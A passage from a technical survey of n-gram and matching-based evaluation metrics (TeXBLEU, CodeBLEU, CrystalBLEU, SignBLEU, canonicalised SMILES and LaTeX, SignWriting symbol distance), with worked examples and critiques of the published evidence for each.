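4. It computes a distance between two tokens: d = [(1 − cos(e₁, e₂))² + tanh(0.1 × |p₁ − p₂|)] / 2. The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction.
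5. For runs of one, two and three tokens, it compares the first run in the output with the first in the reference, the second with the second, and so on. It averages the token distances and subtracts the average from 1.
6. It takes a weighted geometric mean of the three results, without a brevity penalty.

Jung and colleagues dropped BLEU's brevity penalty because equivalent formulas can differ greatly in length. For example, a fraction can be written with `/` or `\frac{}{}`. Adding the penalty back made the metric agree less with human raters.

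The TeXBLEU paper tested the metric on 1,000 formulas that a T5 model wrote from spoken English. Two groups of five people rated each output against its reference from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate), and the groups' ratings correlated at 0.92. The table gives each metric's correlation with the ratings, averaged over both groups and two kinds of correlation coefficient.

| Metric | Average correlation with ratings |
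|---|---|
| TeXBLEU | 0.71 |
| BLEU | 0.38 |
| SacreBLEU | 0.32 |
| Character error rate | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-1 (overlap of single words) | 0.10 |
| Word error rate | −0.04 |

In Reiter's bands, 0.71 is just inside Medium and 0.38 is well inside Low. The tokeniser accounts for only part of the gain. The four correlations were between 0.49 and 0.53 with the tokeniser but no position term, and between 0.54 and 0.65 with the position term but an ordinary tokeniser.

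All the outputs come from one model, so the test doesn't show that TeXBLEU ranks different models correctly. The five older metrics have exactly the same scores here as for the T5 model in *MathBridge*, so the outputs are probably the same ones. If they are, the ratings and scores partly reflect how well the model copied prose, because the references in *MathBridge* include the English text around a formula.

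The published algorithm compares only tokens at the same position in the two strings, so their position encodings are identical and the position term is always zero. Since the term made a difference in the experiment, the program that produced the results presumably differs from the published algorithm. The algorithm also doesn't score any extra tokens in the longer string, so if the reference is `\frac{a}{b}+c` and the model outputs only `\frac{a}{b}`, the score is a perfect 1. But an extra minus sign at the start shifts every later token out of line.

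### Scoring symbols and positions separately

Jiang and colleagues scored coordinates and symbols separately, using mean absolute error for the coordinates. For the symbols, they added chrF2++ (chrF++ with β = 2) to BLEU because some symbols differ in orientation but not in meaning, and a character score gives partial credit for those.

They trained seven models to translate spoken languages into signs. One wrote symbols and numbers as a single long sequence, one wrote only symbols, and five wrote symbols and predicted the coordinates as side outputs attached to each symbol. These five differed in how much weight training gave to the coordinates.

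| Model | BLEU on symbols | chrF2++ on symbols | Error in x | Error in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols and numbers in one sequence | 6.6 | 23.1 | – | – |
| Symbols only | 25.6 | 44.2 | – | – |
| Side outputs, weight 1 | 19.9 | 39.1 | 46.5 | 52.6 |
| Side outputs, weight 0.5 | 21.9 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 52.7 |
| Side outputs, weight 0.2 | 22.9 | 42.0 | 47.4 | 53.0 |
| Side outputs, weight 0.1 | 22.0 | 41.7 | 46.4 | 52.2 |
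| Side outputs, weight 0.01 | 21.0 | 40.9 | 48.4 | 58.3 |

The BLEU scores of 6.6 and 25.6 come from two different models, and both cover only the symbols, as does every BLEU score in the table. The first model had to produce much longer sequences and did so badly. No model in the table has both a full-string score and a symbols-only score, so the experiment doesn't show how much leaving coordinates out of the score changes it.

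A symbols-only score is the same wherever the symbols stand on the page, and the table shows why this is a weakness. The model with the highest BLEU predicts no positions, so nobody could draw its signs. Jiang and colleagues preferred the model with weight 0.1 as the best compromise, though its BLEU was 3.6 points lower.

Scoring only symbols also leaves short outputs with even fewer tokens. "Hello" becomes three tokens, `M`, `S14c20` and `S27106`. It has no 4-grams, so ordinary item-level BLEU can't reach 100 even for a perfect copy. SacreBLEU's "effective order" option avoids this by stopping at the longest n-gram the output contains. Pooling the counts over a whole test set also avoids it.

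The coordinate error pairs numbers by order, so Jiang and colleagues call the comparison "meaningless" once the two symbol sequences stop lining up. Missing symbols alone could produce errors almost as large as the x errors they report. Coordinates are around 500 and a missing one counts as zero, so a model that left out one symbol in eleven, always at the end of a sign, and placed the rest perfectly would have an average error of about 45.

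A partial fix is to compute the coordinate error only for signs whose symbols all match the reference. This error is easy to interpret, but it covers only the signs that were easiest for the model, so the paper must also report what share of all signs they make up.

### Rewriting both strings in a standard form

Many of the harmless edits that lower BLEU are different ways of writing the same object. A program can convert the output and the reference to a canonical form before scoring. For FSW, the simplest rule is to sort each sign's symbols by code. The copy of "Hello" that lists the movement first then becomes identical to the reference, and its BLEU rises from 0 to 100. The rule is wrong only for signs whose symbols overlap.

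Sorting can also make a real error look worse. Suppose a model writes a face, `S30a00`, in place of the hand in "Hello". Without sorting, the face stays in second place and BLEU is 64.3. Sorting moves the face behind the movement symbol because its code is higher, and the score with SacreBLEU's default smoothing drops to 32.2. A wrong hand would stay in second place after sorting and still score 64.3. Sorting by position on the page has a similar flaw, because an error of one unit can swap two symbols that have almost the same x.

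A standard form for positions would help with the centring problem. The program could write each symbol's offset from the previous one, with zeros for the first, instead of absolute coordinates. In the earlier example, where the model leaves out a sign's head, recentring changed every coordinate and BLEU fell to 5.6. With offsets it would be 21.8, since the movement's position relative to the hand doesn't change. However, one misplaced symbol makes two offsets wrong, its own and the next symbol's.

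A program can replace variable names in code with `v1`, `v2` and so on, in order of first appearance. The line `if age < limit: return total` becomes `if v1 < v2: return v3`, and renaming `age` to `years` no longer lowers the score. But `if limit < age: return total` becomes the same text, so an output that reverses the comparison would score 100. The rule is safe only for names that the scored text introduces, such as function parameters, because their order fixes the numbering before the comparison appears. Names defined elsewhere, including library functions, have to stay unchanged. An extra variable near the top of a program also renumbers every later one.

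#### LaTeX formulas

A standard form for LaTeX needs a rule for braces. Adding them to `3x^2+5x^3+C` raises its BLEU against `3x^{2}+5x^{3}+C` from 27.6 to 100, while the version with a wrong coefficient stays at 80.0. The model that Koltcov and colleagues studied usually left out braces, so a few lines of code to add them would presumably have raised its low BLEU without changing the model.

String comparison works well when one program writes all the formulas. In *Neural Machine Translation for Mathematical Formulae*, Petersen, Schubotz and colleagues (2023) exported 307,672 formulas from Mathematica, a computer algebra system, to LaTeX and trained a network to translate them back. On test formulas, 95.1 per cent of the translations matched the original token for token, and BLEU was 99.68. In a second task, translating into a LaTeX dialect with unambiguous commands, braces caused only 0.4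 per cent of the errors, and those formulas were wrong because their braces were unbalanced.

Exact match is more informative than BLEU here. Almost one formula in twenty failed to match, but BLEU was only a third of a point below perfect, because the average formula has 173 Mathematica tokens and a single error affects few of them. For example, one output had the wrong special function but still shared most of its tokens with the reference.

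The same network did far worse on formulas that authors had written by hand. Petersen and colleagues used it to translate formulas from a public collection into Mathematica, then exported the results from Mathematica to LaTeX. Only 0.698 per cent matched the original exactly. The network produced valid Mathematica code for only 16.3 per cent of the formulas, so most of the failures came from invalid code, not differences in notation. Even among the valid translations, only about 4 per cent matched. Petersen and colleagues point out that a match requires the author to have written the formula exactly as Mathematica would, so a perfect translation can fail the test.

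#### Molecules

Chemists have used canonical forms for decades, mostly with SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string by walking from atom to atom along its bonds. The walk can start at any atom, so `CCO` and `OCC` are both correct for ethanol, as *GTR-CoT* (2025) notes. Canonicalisation software ranks the atoms by fixed rules so that it always takes the same walk through a given molecule. Comparing two canonical strings character by character then shows whether they describe the same molecule.

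Canonicalising SMILES strings, which means converting them to a standard form, works only if the same software writes both strings. The original algorithm was a commercial secret, so other developers wrote their own. Kikuchi, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of SMILES Notational Inconsistencies on Chemical Language Model Performance*, give the example of benzene, which is `C1=CC=CC=C1` in the PubChem database and `c1ccccc1` elsewhere. The two strings have only the digit 1 in common. Although they represent the same molecule, the second gets a character-level BLEU of zero and a chrF of 3.2 against the first. Of the 97 papers on chemical language models that they surveyed, 45.4 per cent did not mention canonicalisation.

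Kikuchi and colleagues also rewrote public datasets with RDKit, a widely used chemistry toolkit, and counted the character edits between the original and rewritten strings. The number of edits varied a lot between datasets and was smallest for Tox21, whose strings had apparently already been processed with RDKit. A score against unprocessed references thus depends partly on which database the references came from.

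*Where to cut, how deep* (2026) measures how many tokens change when the same molecules are written as canonical strings from the toolkit OpenBabel instead of RDKit. In samples of 10,000 molecules, 19 to 24 per cent of tokens changed with byte-pair encoding and 9 to 15 per cent with Unigram-LM, a tokeniser that picks the most probable way of splitting a string. A model could therefore get every molecule right and still lose up to about a quarter of its unigram matches, and a larger share of its longer n-gram matches, because its output and the reference follow different toolkits' canonical forms.

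Canonicalisation doesn't make string distance a good measure of how similar two different molecules are. *SMILES alignment* (Tang and Liberles, 2025) took molecules from the Krebs cycle and replaced one oxygen atom with sulfur. If the rest of the string had stayed the same, each new molecule would have been exactly one character away from the original. But the edit distances varied, with standard deviations between 1.7 and 3.3 characters depending on the molecule, so the swap must sometimes have changed the order in which the string lists the atoms. A model that gets one atom wrong can therefore lose matches elsewhere in the string too. More uniform strings help. In *The LUX Score*, a study of fats and related molecules, string comparison could distinguish 17 versions of a molecule that differed only in the position of one group, because the researchers had written all the strings from a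 common template.

Software also can't restore information that a string lacks. Some molecules exist in mirror-image forms, which SMILES marks with `@` or `@@`. L-alanine is `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O`, while `CC(N)C(=O)O` doesn't specify the form. In the datasets Kikuchi and colleagues examined, about half of the molecules with mirror-image forms lacked complete marks. If the reference has no marks and the model correctly adds them, the strings differ even after canonicalisation.

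Two recent papers compute BLEU on SMILES differently, so their scores are not comparable. *MolGVR* (2026) computes corpus-level BLEU over the characters of canonical strings, while *MolDeTox* (2026) reports unigram-only BLEU alongside exact match after canonicalisation. The choice of tokeniser alone may matter less, since *IMG2SMI* (2021), which studied reading molecules from images, found no significant differences between tokenisers when it scored SMILES with BLEU.

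Canonicalisation also detects invalid molecules, because the software must parse each string first. BLEU can give an invalid molecule a high score. *Chemical Language Model Linker* (2024) describes an output that is perfect except for one missing closing parenthesis, which makes the molecule invalid. If the reference has 40 characters and the missing parenthesis is near the middle, character-level BLEU is still about 93. *AtomDisc* (2025) discards invalid strings before computing its final scores, so a model that outputs invalid strings for hard molecules can get a better average than one that gets them slightly wrong. Counting each invalid string as zero avoids this.

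### Where standard forms stop working

A standard form is enough when the equivalent spellings are few and known, as with braces, symbol order or the starting atom of a molecule. If the rules cover all of them, exact match after rewriting is a complete test of correctness, and BLEU is useful only for grading the wrong answers. If the rules cover only some, an answer that matches the reference is still correct, as long as no rule merges things that differ. Answers that don't match may also be correct, so the share of exact matches is a lower limit on the share of correct answers.

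Another option is to list the alternatives as extra references. Volbach and Schlippe (2026), in *How Well Can LLMs Verbalize Mathematical Formulas?*, scored spoken-English versions of formulas against up to five approved wordings each. This suits a handful of wordings, but a sign with six symbols has 720 possible orders, and sorting the symbols handles all of them at once. Adding references also raises BLEU for the same output, so formulas with more approved wordings have an advantage.

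Which outputs count as equivalent depends on the task. *Evaluating the Progression of Large Language Model Capabilities for Small-Molecule Drug Design* (2026) treats two molecules as equal if they match after removing salts and merging tautomers, forms of a molecule that differ in where a hydrogen atom sits. A chemist studying one particular tautomer would want to keep them separate. Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents*, tested programs that read formulas from page images. They normalised different LaTeX spellings of the same symbol but counted an equation with its sides swapped as an error, because the program had not reproduced the page. The swap would be harmless for a model that solves equations. They also found near-perfect scores on pages where a program had rewritten Eastern Arabic digits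 as Western ones. Merging the two sets of digits before scoring would hide this error completely.

*MathBridge* says a metric should treat LaTeX expressions as identical if they compile into the same formula, and it criticises SacreBLEU for not accounting for the fact that `\frac` and `/` both mean division. But `\frac{a}{b}` and `a/b` look different in print, so comparing the rendered formulas would not match them either.

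There are too many equivalences beyond notation to list. `(a+b)^2` equals `a^2+2ab+b^2`, and a program can sort a list in dozens of ways. Algebra software can decide whether two polynomials are equal by expanding them, but no procedure can decide equality for all formulas that combine functions such as sine and absolute value. Nor can any algorithm tell, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same result. A rewriting tool can therefore cover only selected cases, and a correct program that uses a different method from its reference will still score badly.

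## N-gram metrics adapted to code and parallel signals

Converting outputs to a standard form changes the strings before scoring. Researchers have also left the strings alone and changed what the metric counts. Two of the best-known metrics made this way, CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU, are for program code. A third, SignBLEU, is for sign language, where the hands and face convey meaning at the same time.

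### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, combine four scores in a weighted sum:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × BLEU-weighted + γ × Match-AST + δ × Match-DF

Each part runs from 0 to 100, and by default each weight is 0.25.

- **BLEU** is the ordinary score over tokens.
- **BLEU-weighted** uses single tokens only, with the usual brevity penalty. A keyword of the language, such as `int` or `return`, counts five times as much as any other token.
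- **Match-AST** compares abstract syntax trees, which show how a program's statements and expressions nest. The metric parses both programs, removes the leaves of the trees, where the names are, and takes the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the output.
- **Match-DF** compares data flow. For each use of a variable, the metric records where its value came from. It renames the variables `var_0`, `var_1` and so on, and takes the share of the reference's records that also occur in the output.

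Data flow catches errors the other parts miss. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the mean of an array, stored in `y`, but returns `x`. BLEU is 95.47 and the syntax match is 100, because only a name has changed. The data flow differs because the returned value comes from another variable.

The CodeBLEU paper's worked example is a short Java method with four mistakes: a wrong type, a wrong constant, a wrong variable name and a missing closing brace. BLEU is 75.43 and the keyword-weighted score is 74.91. The output contains 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees (61.90) and two of its three data-flow records (66.67). The average of these four scores, 69.73, is the CodeBLEU score. In a second example, only a variable's name differs from the reference, so the program is correct. BLEU is 75.71, but CodeBLEU is 88.04 because the tree and the data flow match perfectly.

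CodeBLEU therefore ranks these two outputs correctly and by a wide margin, while BLEU scores them almost equally. The first program still gets about 70, even though its missing brace would keep it from compiling. The tree and data-flow scores also measure only recall, so an output that contains everything in the reference but adds a harmful line gets full marks on both.

The comparison sign is a leaf of the parser's tree too, and that leaves a gap. Take this function, which has 17 tokens:

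`def f(age, limit, total): if age < limit: return total`

The table applies the published formulas to the two changes used earlier, reversing the comparison (a bug) and renaming `age` to `years` throughout (harmless).

| | `<` changed to `>` | `age` renamed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 82.8 | 64.2 |
| Keyword-weighted BLEU | 96.6 | 93.1 |
| Syntax-tree match | 100 | 100 |
| Data-flow match | 100 | 100 |
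| CodeBLEU | 94.8 | 89.3 |

CodeBLEU narrows the gap from 18.6 points to 5.5, but the buggy copy still scores higher. Neither structural part is affected by the reversed comparison, so only the token counts reflect the bug.

#### The original evidence

Ren and colleagues tested CodeBLEU on three tasks: writing Java methods from descriptions, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java. They compared three or four systems per task, and ten programmers rated 50 outputs from each system on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the reported correlations between each metric's average score for a system and the programmers' average rating.

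| | Writing Java | Java to C# | Fixing bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| Exact match | 0.912 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.979 |

These correlations are high, but each is based on only three or four points. In every task, BLEU, exact match, CodeBLEU and the programmers ranked the systems in the same order, so the study has no case where CodeBLEU ranked two systems correctly and BLEU did not. CodeBLEU's largest advantage over BLEU, on bug fixing, also seems to be a mistake. The system averages printed in the paper give BLEU a correlation of about 0.98, level with CodeBLEU's, rather than the reported 0.923.

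The same averages show that a CodeBLEU score has no fixed meaning across tasks. The weakest bug-fixing system scored 80.81, although programmers gave it only 1.378 out of 5 and 3 per cent of its outputs matched the reference exactly. A bug fix, like other edits, leaves most of the code the same whether or not it works. The best system for writing Java scored 30.96, and programmers gave it 3.125. In the translation task, one of the four "systems" was a group of human experts, whose translations scored 84.75, two points above the best model.

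Ren and colleagues also varied the weights. Giving 0.4 each to the tree and data-flow parts and 0.1 each to the two token scores produced slightly higher correlations (0.981, 0.975 and 0.980), and they recommend these weights for general use. With so few systems, the improvement is too small to mean much, but the choice of weights changes individual scores. The score for the Java method with four mistakes drops from 69.7 to 66.5, and the score for the correct method with a renamed variable rises from 88.0 to 95.2. A paper that reports CodeBLEU should therefore state its weights.

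Later tests on individual outputs were less favourable to CodeBLEU. Evtikhiev and colleagues found that chrF matched programmers' grades better than CodeBLEU did. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) reported that CodeBLEU correlated only weakly with whether programs pass their tests.

### CrystalBLEU

Programming languages are repetitive. Two Java programs with nothing in common will both contain `) {`, `int i = 0` and `; }`, because the grammar demands some of these runs and habit supplies the rest. Eghbali and Pradel (2022), in *CrystalBLEU*, call them trivially shared n-grams. Suppose the reference adds up an array:

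`for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { sum += a[i]; }`

and the model's output prints the numbers from 0 to n − 1:

`for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { System.out.println(i); }`

The output matches 18 of its 25 unigrams, 15 of 24 bigrams, 13 of 23 trigrams and 12 of 22 4-grams, which gives a BLEU score of 61.0. Every match comes from the loop header or, in the body, from punctuation and the counter `i`.

CrystalBLEU removes such matches. The code in the *CrystalBLEU* repository does it in three steps:

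1. Take a large sample of code in the same language and extract every n-gram of length one to four.
2. Pool all four lengths, count how often each n-gram occurs, and keep the k most frequent as an ignore list. The default k is 500.
3. Compute BLEU, leaving the n-grams on the list out of both the matches and the totals.

If the ignore list contains every n-gram in the loop header, plus `}` and `; }`, no matches remain in the example and the score falls from 61.0 to zero.

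The benefit is smaller when the shared material is less routine. In the earlier CoNaLa example, the answer `set(['a','b','b'])` got a BLEU of 48.09. If the list removes every n-gram made up only of punctuation, the precisions become 2/4, 4/7, 6/10 and 8/13, and the score falls to 36.8. That is still high for an answer that joins no strings. The remaining matches are runs such as `'a','b'`, which come from the list of strings in the question.

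#### Distinguishability and the choice of k

Eghbali and Pradel judged their metric, CrystalBLEU, by its distinguishability, the average score of pairs of programs that do the same thing divided by the average score of pairs that do different things. A value of 1 means the metric doesn't separate the two groups. They used two existing datasets and a new one of programs labelled as equivalent. CrystalBLEU distinguished similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as BLEU and CodeBLEU.

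That is good evidence that boilerplate inflates BLEU and that removing it helps. But a ratio of averages can exaggerate the improvement. If equivalent programs score 0.6 and unrelated ones 0.3, the ratio is 2. Squaring the scores gives 0.36 and 0.09, a ratio of 4, although the squared metric ranks every pair as before. The ratio also rises steeply as the scores of unrelated programs approach zero, and CrystalBLEU pushes them toward zero. A developer comparing two good models needs a metric that can tell a correct program from one with a small bug, which is harder than telling equivalent programs from unrelated ones.

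A small k leaves boilerplate in the score, and a large one removes some n-grams that carry meaning. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, cite a recommended range of 100 to 1,000 for Java and C++, and use 500. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) uses 50. The sample of code matters as much as k. Bauerfeind and colleagues built their list of 500 from only 116 scripts in Scenic, a language for describing driving simulations. Scripts in their dataset average 32 lines, so the sample has fewer than 4,000 lines. In a sample that small, the 500 most frequent n-grams may include some that specify which car is doing what.

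Another problem is that operators are among the most frequent tokens in any programming language, so CrystalBLEU can ignore them even when they matter. If the ignore list contains individual keywords, operators and punctuation marks, CrystalBLEU drops the wrong `>` from the unigram count in the 17-token function above. The buggy copy then scores 84.1, up from 82.8 with BLEU. The harmless renaming drops from 64.2 to 60.9 because the only unigrams still counted are names. CrystalBLEU reduces the credit that unrelated programs get for boilerplate, but it makes this ranking worse because it cannot distinguish important differences from unimportant ones.

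BLEU, CrystalBLEU and CodeBLEU cannot detect that two differently written programs do the same thing. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reference is a Java method that searches a list and returns the position of an item. One candidate keeps the reference's loop but returns only true or false. The other loops through the list by index and returns the right position. BLEU and CrystalBLEU both give the wrong method the higher score. Zhou and colleagues point out that CodeBLEU can fail in the same way, because two valid solutions may have different syntax trees and data flow.

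#### Recent use

Papers still report CrystalBLEU, usually alongside other checks. *CIgrate* (2025) uses language models to convert the configuration files that tell a server how to build and test software. CrystalBLEU is a sensible choice here because these files are full of standard lines. The paper also uses a linter, which checks whether a file is valid.

Bauerfeind and colleagues had 11 researchers rate driving simulations from five models and compared the ratings with BLEU, chrF, CrystalBLEU and edit similarity. Edit similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the reference and n is the length of the longer string. It correlated most strongly with the ratings, and its advantage over BLEU was statistically significant. Bauerfeind and colleagues recommend combining it with a check that the script compiles. They note that compilation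 alone can also mislead, because a script containing only comments compiles.

### Code metrics as plagiarism detectors

Similar wording is at best a proxy for the correctness of generated code, but it is much closer to what a teacher looks for when checking homework for copying. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, tested CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU and three other code metrics on plagiarism detection and compared them with two established detectors, JPlag and Dolos.

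The test used two sets of Java programs. ConPlag has 911 pairs of solutions from programming contests, 251 of them plagiarised. It comes in two versions, one as submitted and one with the contestants' template code removed by hand. IRPlag has 460 pairs from seven beginners' exercises, 365 of them plagiarised. Its other pairs are independent solutions to the same exercise. A good detector has to give these pairs low scores even though both programs do the same job, so a metric that scored equivalent programs highly would not work here.

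Ebrahim and Joy measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random plagiarised pair higher than a random innocent one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the pooled data, Dolos reached 0.864, CrystalBLEU 0.850, CodeBLEU 0.837 and JPlag 0.777. The detectors clean up code before comparing it, so Ebrahim and Joy then removed comments, extra spaces and import lines for the metrics too. This raised CrystalBLEU to 0.879, ahead of Dolos.

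They also broke the results down by how thoroughly the copier had disguised the program. The table gives AUROC after the clean-up.

| Disguise | CrystalBLEU | CodeBLEU | Dolos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and spacing changed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Names changed | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Declarations added, removed or reordered | 0.976 | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| Functions merged, split or given new parameters | 0.834 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
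| Loops and conditions replaced by equivalents | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.790 |
| Decision logic rewritten | 0.767 | 0.743 | 0.690 |

The metrics detect lightly disguised copies almost perfectly. They do much worse when the copier replaces a `for` loop with a `while` loop or rewrites a condition without changing the program's behavior. Two correct solutions to a programming task differ in the same kinds of ways. If a score drops this much for an adapted copy, it will tend to drop further for a program someone else wrote from scratch.

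The study also reports separate scores for the parts of CodeBLEU. On the original code in the template-free version of ConPlag, the syntax-tree match scored 0.893, the n-gram part 0.765, and data flow 0.702. The combined score was 0.839, so averaging in the other parts made CodeBLEU worse at this task than the syntax-tree match alone.

Removing templates by hand raised CrystalBLEU from 0.770 to 0.887, again before the clean-up. If CrystalBLEU's ignore list had already filtered out all the shared boilerplate, the manual removal should have made little difference. Contest templates can be many lines long, and a list of 500 short n-grams for a whole language probably catches only part of them.

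The pooled figures count every ConPlag pair twice, once per version, and the results cover only Java programs. JPlag was used to build ConPlag, so the dataset may favour JPlag. Ebrahim and Joy labelled the level of disguise in ConPlag themselves. They suggest using the metrics to flag suspicious pairs and leaving the final decision to a person.

Ebrahim and Joy also describe a test by Dristi and Dwyer on 3,117 pairs of Python programs labelled by whether they behave alike. CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU and two neural metrics all did much worse on pairs that looked alike but behaved differently, or behaved alike but looked different. CodeBLEU's scores rose with surface similarity, which makes it better at finding copied homework but worse at measuring correctness.

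### SignBLEU

Sign languages use several channels at once. Each hand can make its own sign while the eyebrows, mouth and head add grammar or meaning. Many translation systems output only a sequence of glosses, written labels for signs such as HOUSE or GO, and ignore everything but the hands. *SignBLEU* (Kim, Huerta-Enochian and colleagues, 2024) presents a metric for systems that output glosses on several channels.

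SignBLEU first turns the signing into a grid with one row per channel. A new column starts whenever a signal on any channel begins or ends, and a signal that spans several columns is marked as continuing. The grid keeps the order and overlap of signals but not their durations.

For example, a signer says "Yesterday I didn't go to school" with four signs and a head shake that lasts through the last two. (The glosses here are simplified.)

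| Channel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | YESTERDAY | I | GO | SCHOOL |
| Head | – | – | shake | shake (continued) |

The metric then counts two kinds of n-gram. Temporal n-grams are runs along a row, where a continued signal counts once and gaps don't count. Channel n-grams are unordered sets of signals in the same column. The reference has five temporal unigrams (the four signs and the shake), three temporal bigrams and two channel pairs (GO with the shake and SCHOOL with the shake). SignBLEU computes a clipped precision for each kind, takes their geometric mean and applies a brevity penalty based on the number of glosses.

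Suppose a model gets all the signs right but starts and ends the head shake one sign too early, so that it covers I and GO. All five unigrams and all three bigrams match, but only one of the output's two channel pairs matches. With equal weights, the score is 100 × (1 × 1 × 1/2)^(1/3) = 79.4. BLEU on the hand glosses alone would be 100.

Some timing errors do not lower the SignBLEU score. If the head shake covers only GO, the output's only channel pair is in the reference, so all three precisions are 1. The number of glosses is unchanged, so there is no brevity penalty and the score is 100. SignBLEU computes precision from the pairs in the output, and its brevity penalty counts glosses, not pairs. It therefore penalizes too much overlap between signals but may not penalize too little.

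#### Agreement with signers

Kim and colleagues ran two tests against human judgment, both with Korean Sign Language. In one, four native signers ranked the videos in each of 147 sets of four by similarity to a reference video. In 115 of the sets, the videos differed a lot in meaning, and plain BLEU on the hand glosses agreed best with the signers, who said afterwards that they could mostly ignore the face. In the other 32 sets, the videos shared over 90 per cent of their glosses, and SignBLEU with all channels and with channel n-grams agreed best.

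In the other test, two signers filmed themselves performing 53 machine translations, and 18 people rated the videos for naturalness and for fidelity to the reference. One version of SignBLEU had the highest correlation with naturalness, and another had the highest correlation with fidelity. Both used only the hand channels, so this test supports counting simultaneous hand signs but gives no support for including the face. The corpus consists of emergency alerts and weather forecasts, and Kim and colleagues note that the face may matter less there than in spontaneous signing.

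The number of SignBLEU versions also weakens the evidence. The metric has separate settings for the longest temporal n-gram and the largest channel n-gram, and Kim and colleagues report up to 24 combinations. Choosing the best of 24 on 53 translations gives SignBLEU an advantage over a handful of older metrics, because some combinations can score well by chance.

SignBLEU's system-level experiment had no human ratings. The researchers drew random sets of sentences from German, Korean and American sign language corpora, treated half of each set as if it were a translation of the other half, and checked how well metric scores on the signing correlated with BLEU scores on the matching spoken-language text. The best SignBLEU version beat the best older metric on all three corpora, with rank correlations of 0.422 against 0.279 for German, 0.326 against 0.309 for Korean and 0.703 against 0.614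 for American. All three winning versions counted no channel n-grams, and their advantage came from keeping each hand's signs in a separate row. Because the experiment compared metrics against BLEU, it also favours those that behave like BLEU.

Kim and colleagues suggest single glosses plus channel pairs as a simple default, though its results on the German corpus ranged from poor to middling. They advise researchers to choose the setting by comparing SignBLEU scores with human ratings of their own data, or with BLEU on spoken-language text if they have no ratings. SignBLEU prints a line recording its settings, as SacreBLEU does.

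#### Written signs

SignBLEU works on glosses, not SignWriting, but its unordered sets would solve one of the problems with FSW. If each written sign were a column and its symbols were the signals, the hand and movement in "Hello" would form the same pair in either order, so listing the movement first would no longer lower the score. But SignBLEU compares labels exactly, as BLEU does, so it would still give no credit for near misses, and its grid has no place for coordinates. Metrics that count n-grams along the links of a graph don't depend on a fixed order either, but they also require labels to match exactly.

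## Matching parts by similarity and position

SignBLEU uses unordered sets to solve the problem of listing order, but it still counts only identical labels as matches. Other metrics split the output and the reference into parts, pair each part with its best counterpart, and score each pair by similarity instead of comparing n-grams. Such metrics exist for written signs, graphs of sentence meaning, and tables.

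### The symbol distance metric

People searching SignWriting texts met the problem of near misses before anyone trained translation models on the script. Writers introduce small differences when they write the same sign, and a search for identical copies misses them. Costa, Dimuro and Freitas (2004), in *A Sign Matching Technique to Support Searches in Sign Language Texts*, described a way to match signs that tolerates these differences. Moryossef and colleagues later built a similar tolerance into a score, the symbol distance metric, which compares two signs in five steps:

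1. For every pairing of an output symbol with a reference symbol, the program computes a distance. It adds up the differences in base shape, orientation, rotation and position, each with its own weight.
2. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, pairs the symbols so that the total distance is as small as possible.
3. A non-linear function, whose curve depends on a constant α, brings the distances into a fixed range. The mean over the pairs is D̄.
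4. A length factor L penalises a difference in the number of symbols. If the output has h symbols and the reference has r, then L = (|h − r| / (max(h, r) + 1))^β.
5. The program multiplies (1 − D̄) by (1 − L) and rescales the result with a third constant, γ. The score runs from 0 to 1, and identical signs get 1.

Optimal matching is more reliable than pairing each symbol with its nearest neighbour. Suppose a sign has two hands of the same shape at x = 480 and x = 500, and the output places both 19 units too far right, at 499 and 519. Pairing the nearest symbols first would join 499 with 500 and leave 519 for 480, a total distance of 40 units. The Hungarian algorithm correctly joins 499 with 480 and 519 with 500, a total of 38. Recentring a sign after a model has left out the head causes this kind of shift. It sharply lowers the BLEU score, but with optimal matching it only adds a small position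 distance to each pair.

The table applies the five steps to the edits of "Hello" that BLEU ranked so badly.

| Change to the sign | Distances of the matched pairs | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same symbols, other order | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hand 1 unit to the right | Tiny for the hand, 0 for the movement | 0 | Just below 1 |
| Hand 200 units to the right | Larger for the hand, 0 for the movement | 0 | Lower |
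| Wrong handshape | Set by the weight for shape; 0 for the movement | 0 | Lower |
| Movement left out | 0 for the one remaining pair | (1/3)^β | 1 − (1/3)^β before rescaling |

The reordered sign now gets a full score, and the small shift scores higher than the large one. Whether a wrong handshape lowers the score more than a 200-unit shift depends on the weights, which Moryossef and colleagues set by hand. They don't report the weights or the values of α, β and γ in the paper, so readers have to look for them in the toolkit's code.

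D̄ covers only matched pairs, so a symbol that the model leaves out affects only the length factor, L. Suppose a model gets the hand right in a two-symbol sign but the movement as wrong as possible, with a normalised distance of 1. The score before rescaling is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If the model had left out the movement, the score would be 1 − (1/3)^β, or 0.67 when β is 1. With that setting, a model can score higher by omitting symbols it is unsure of. L also depends only on how many symbols are missing, so leaving out the mouth is penalised the same as leaving out a small contact mark, even where only the mouth distinguishes two signs.

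The toolkit also treats a sequence of signs as a set. A set suits the symbols within one sign, because Slevinski defines the sign's box as a two-dimensional arrangement of symbols. But the order of signs in a sentence carries meaning, and a set has no order, so a translation with its signs shuffled should score as well as the unshuffled one.

### Two tests on SignBank

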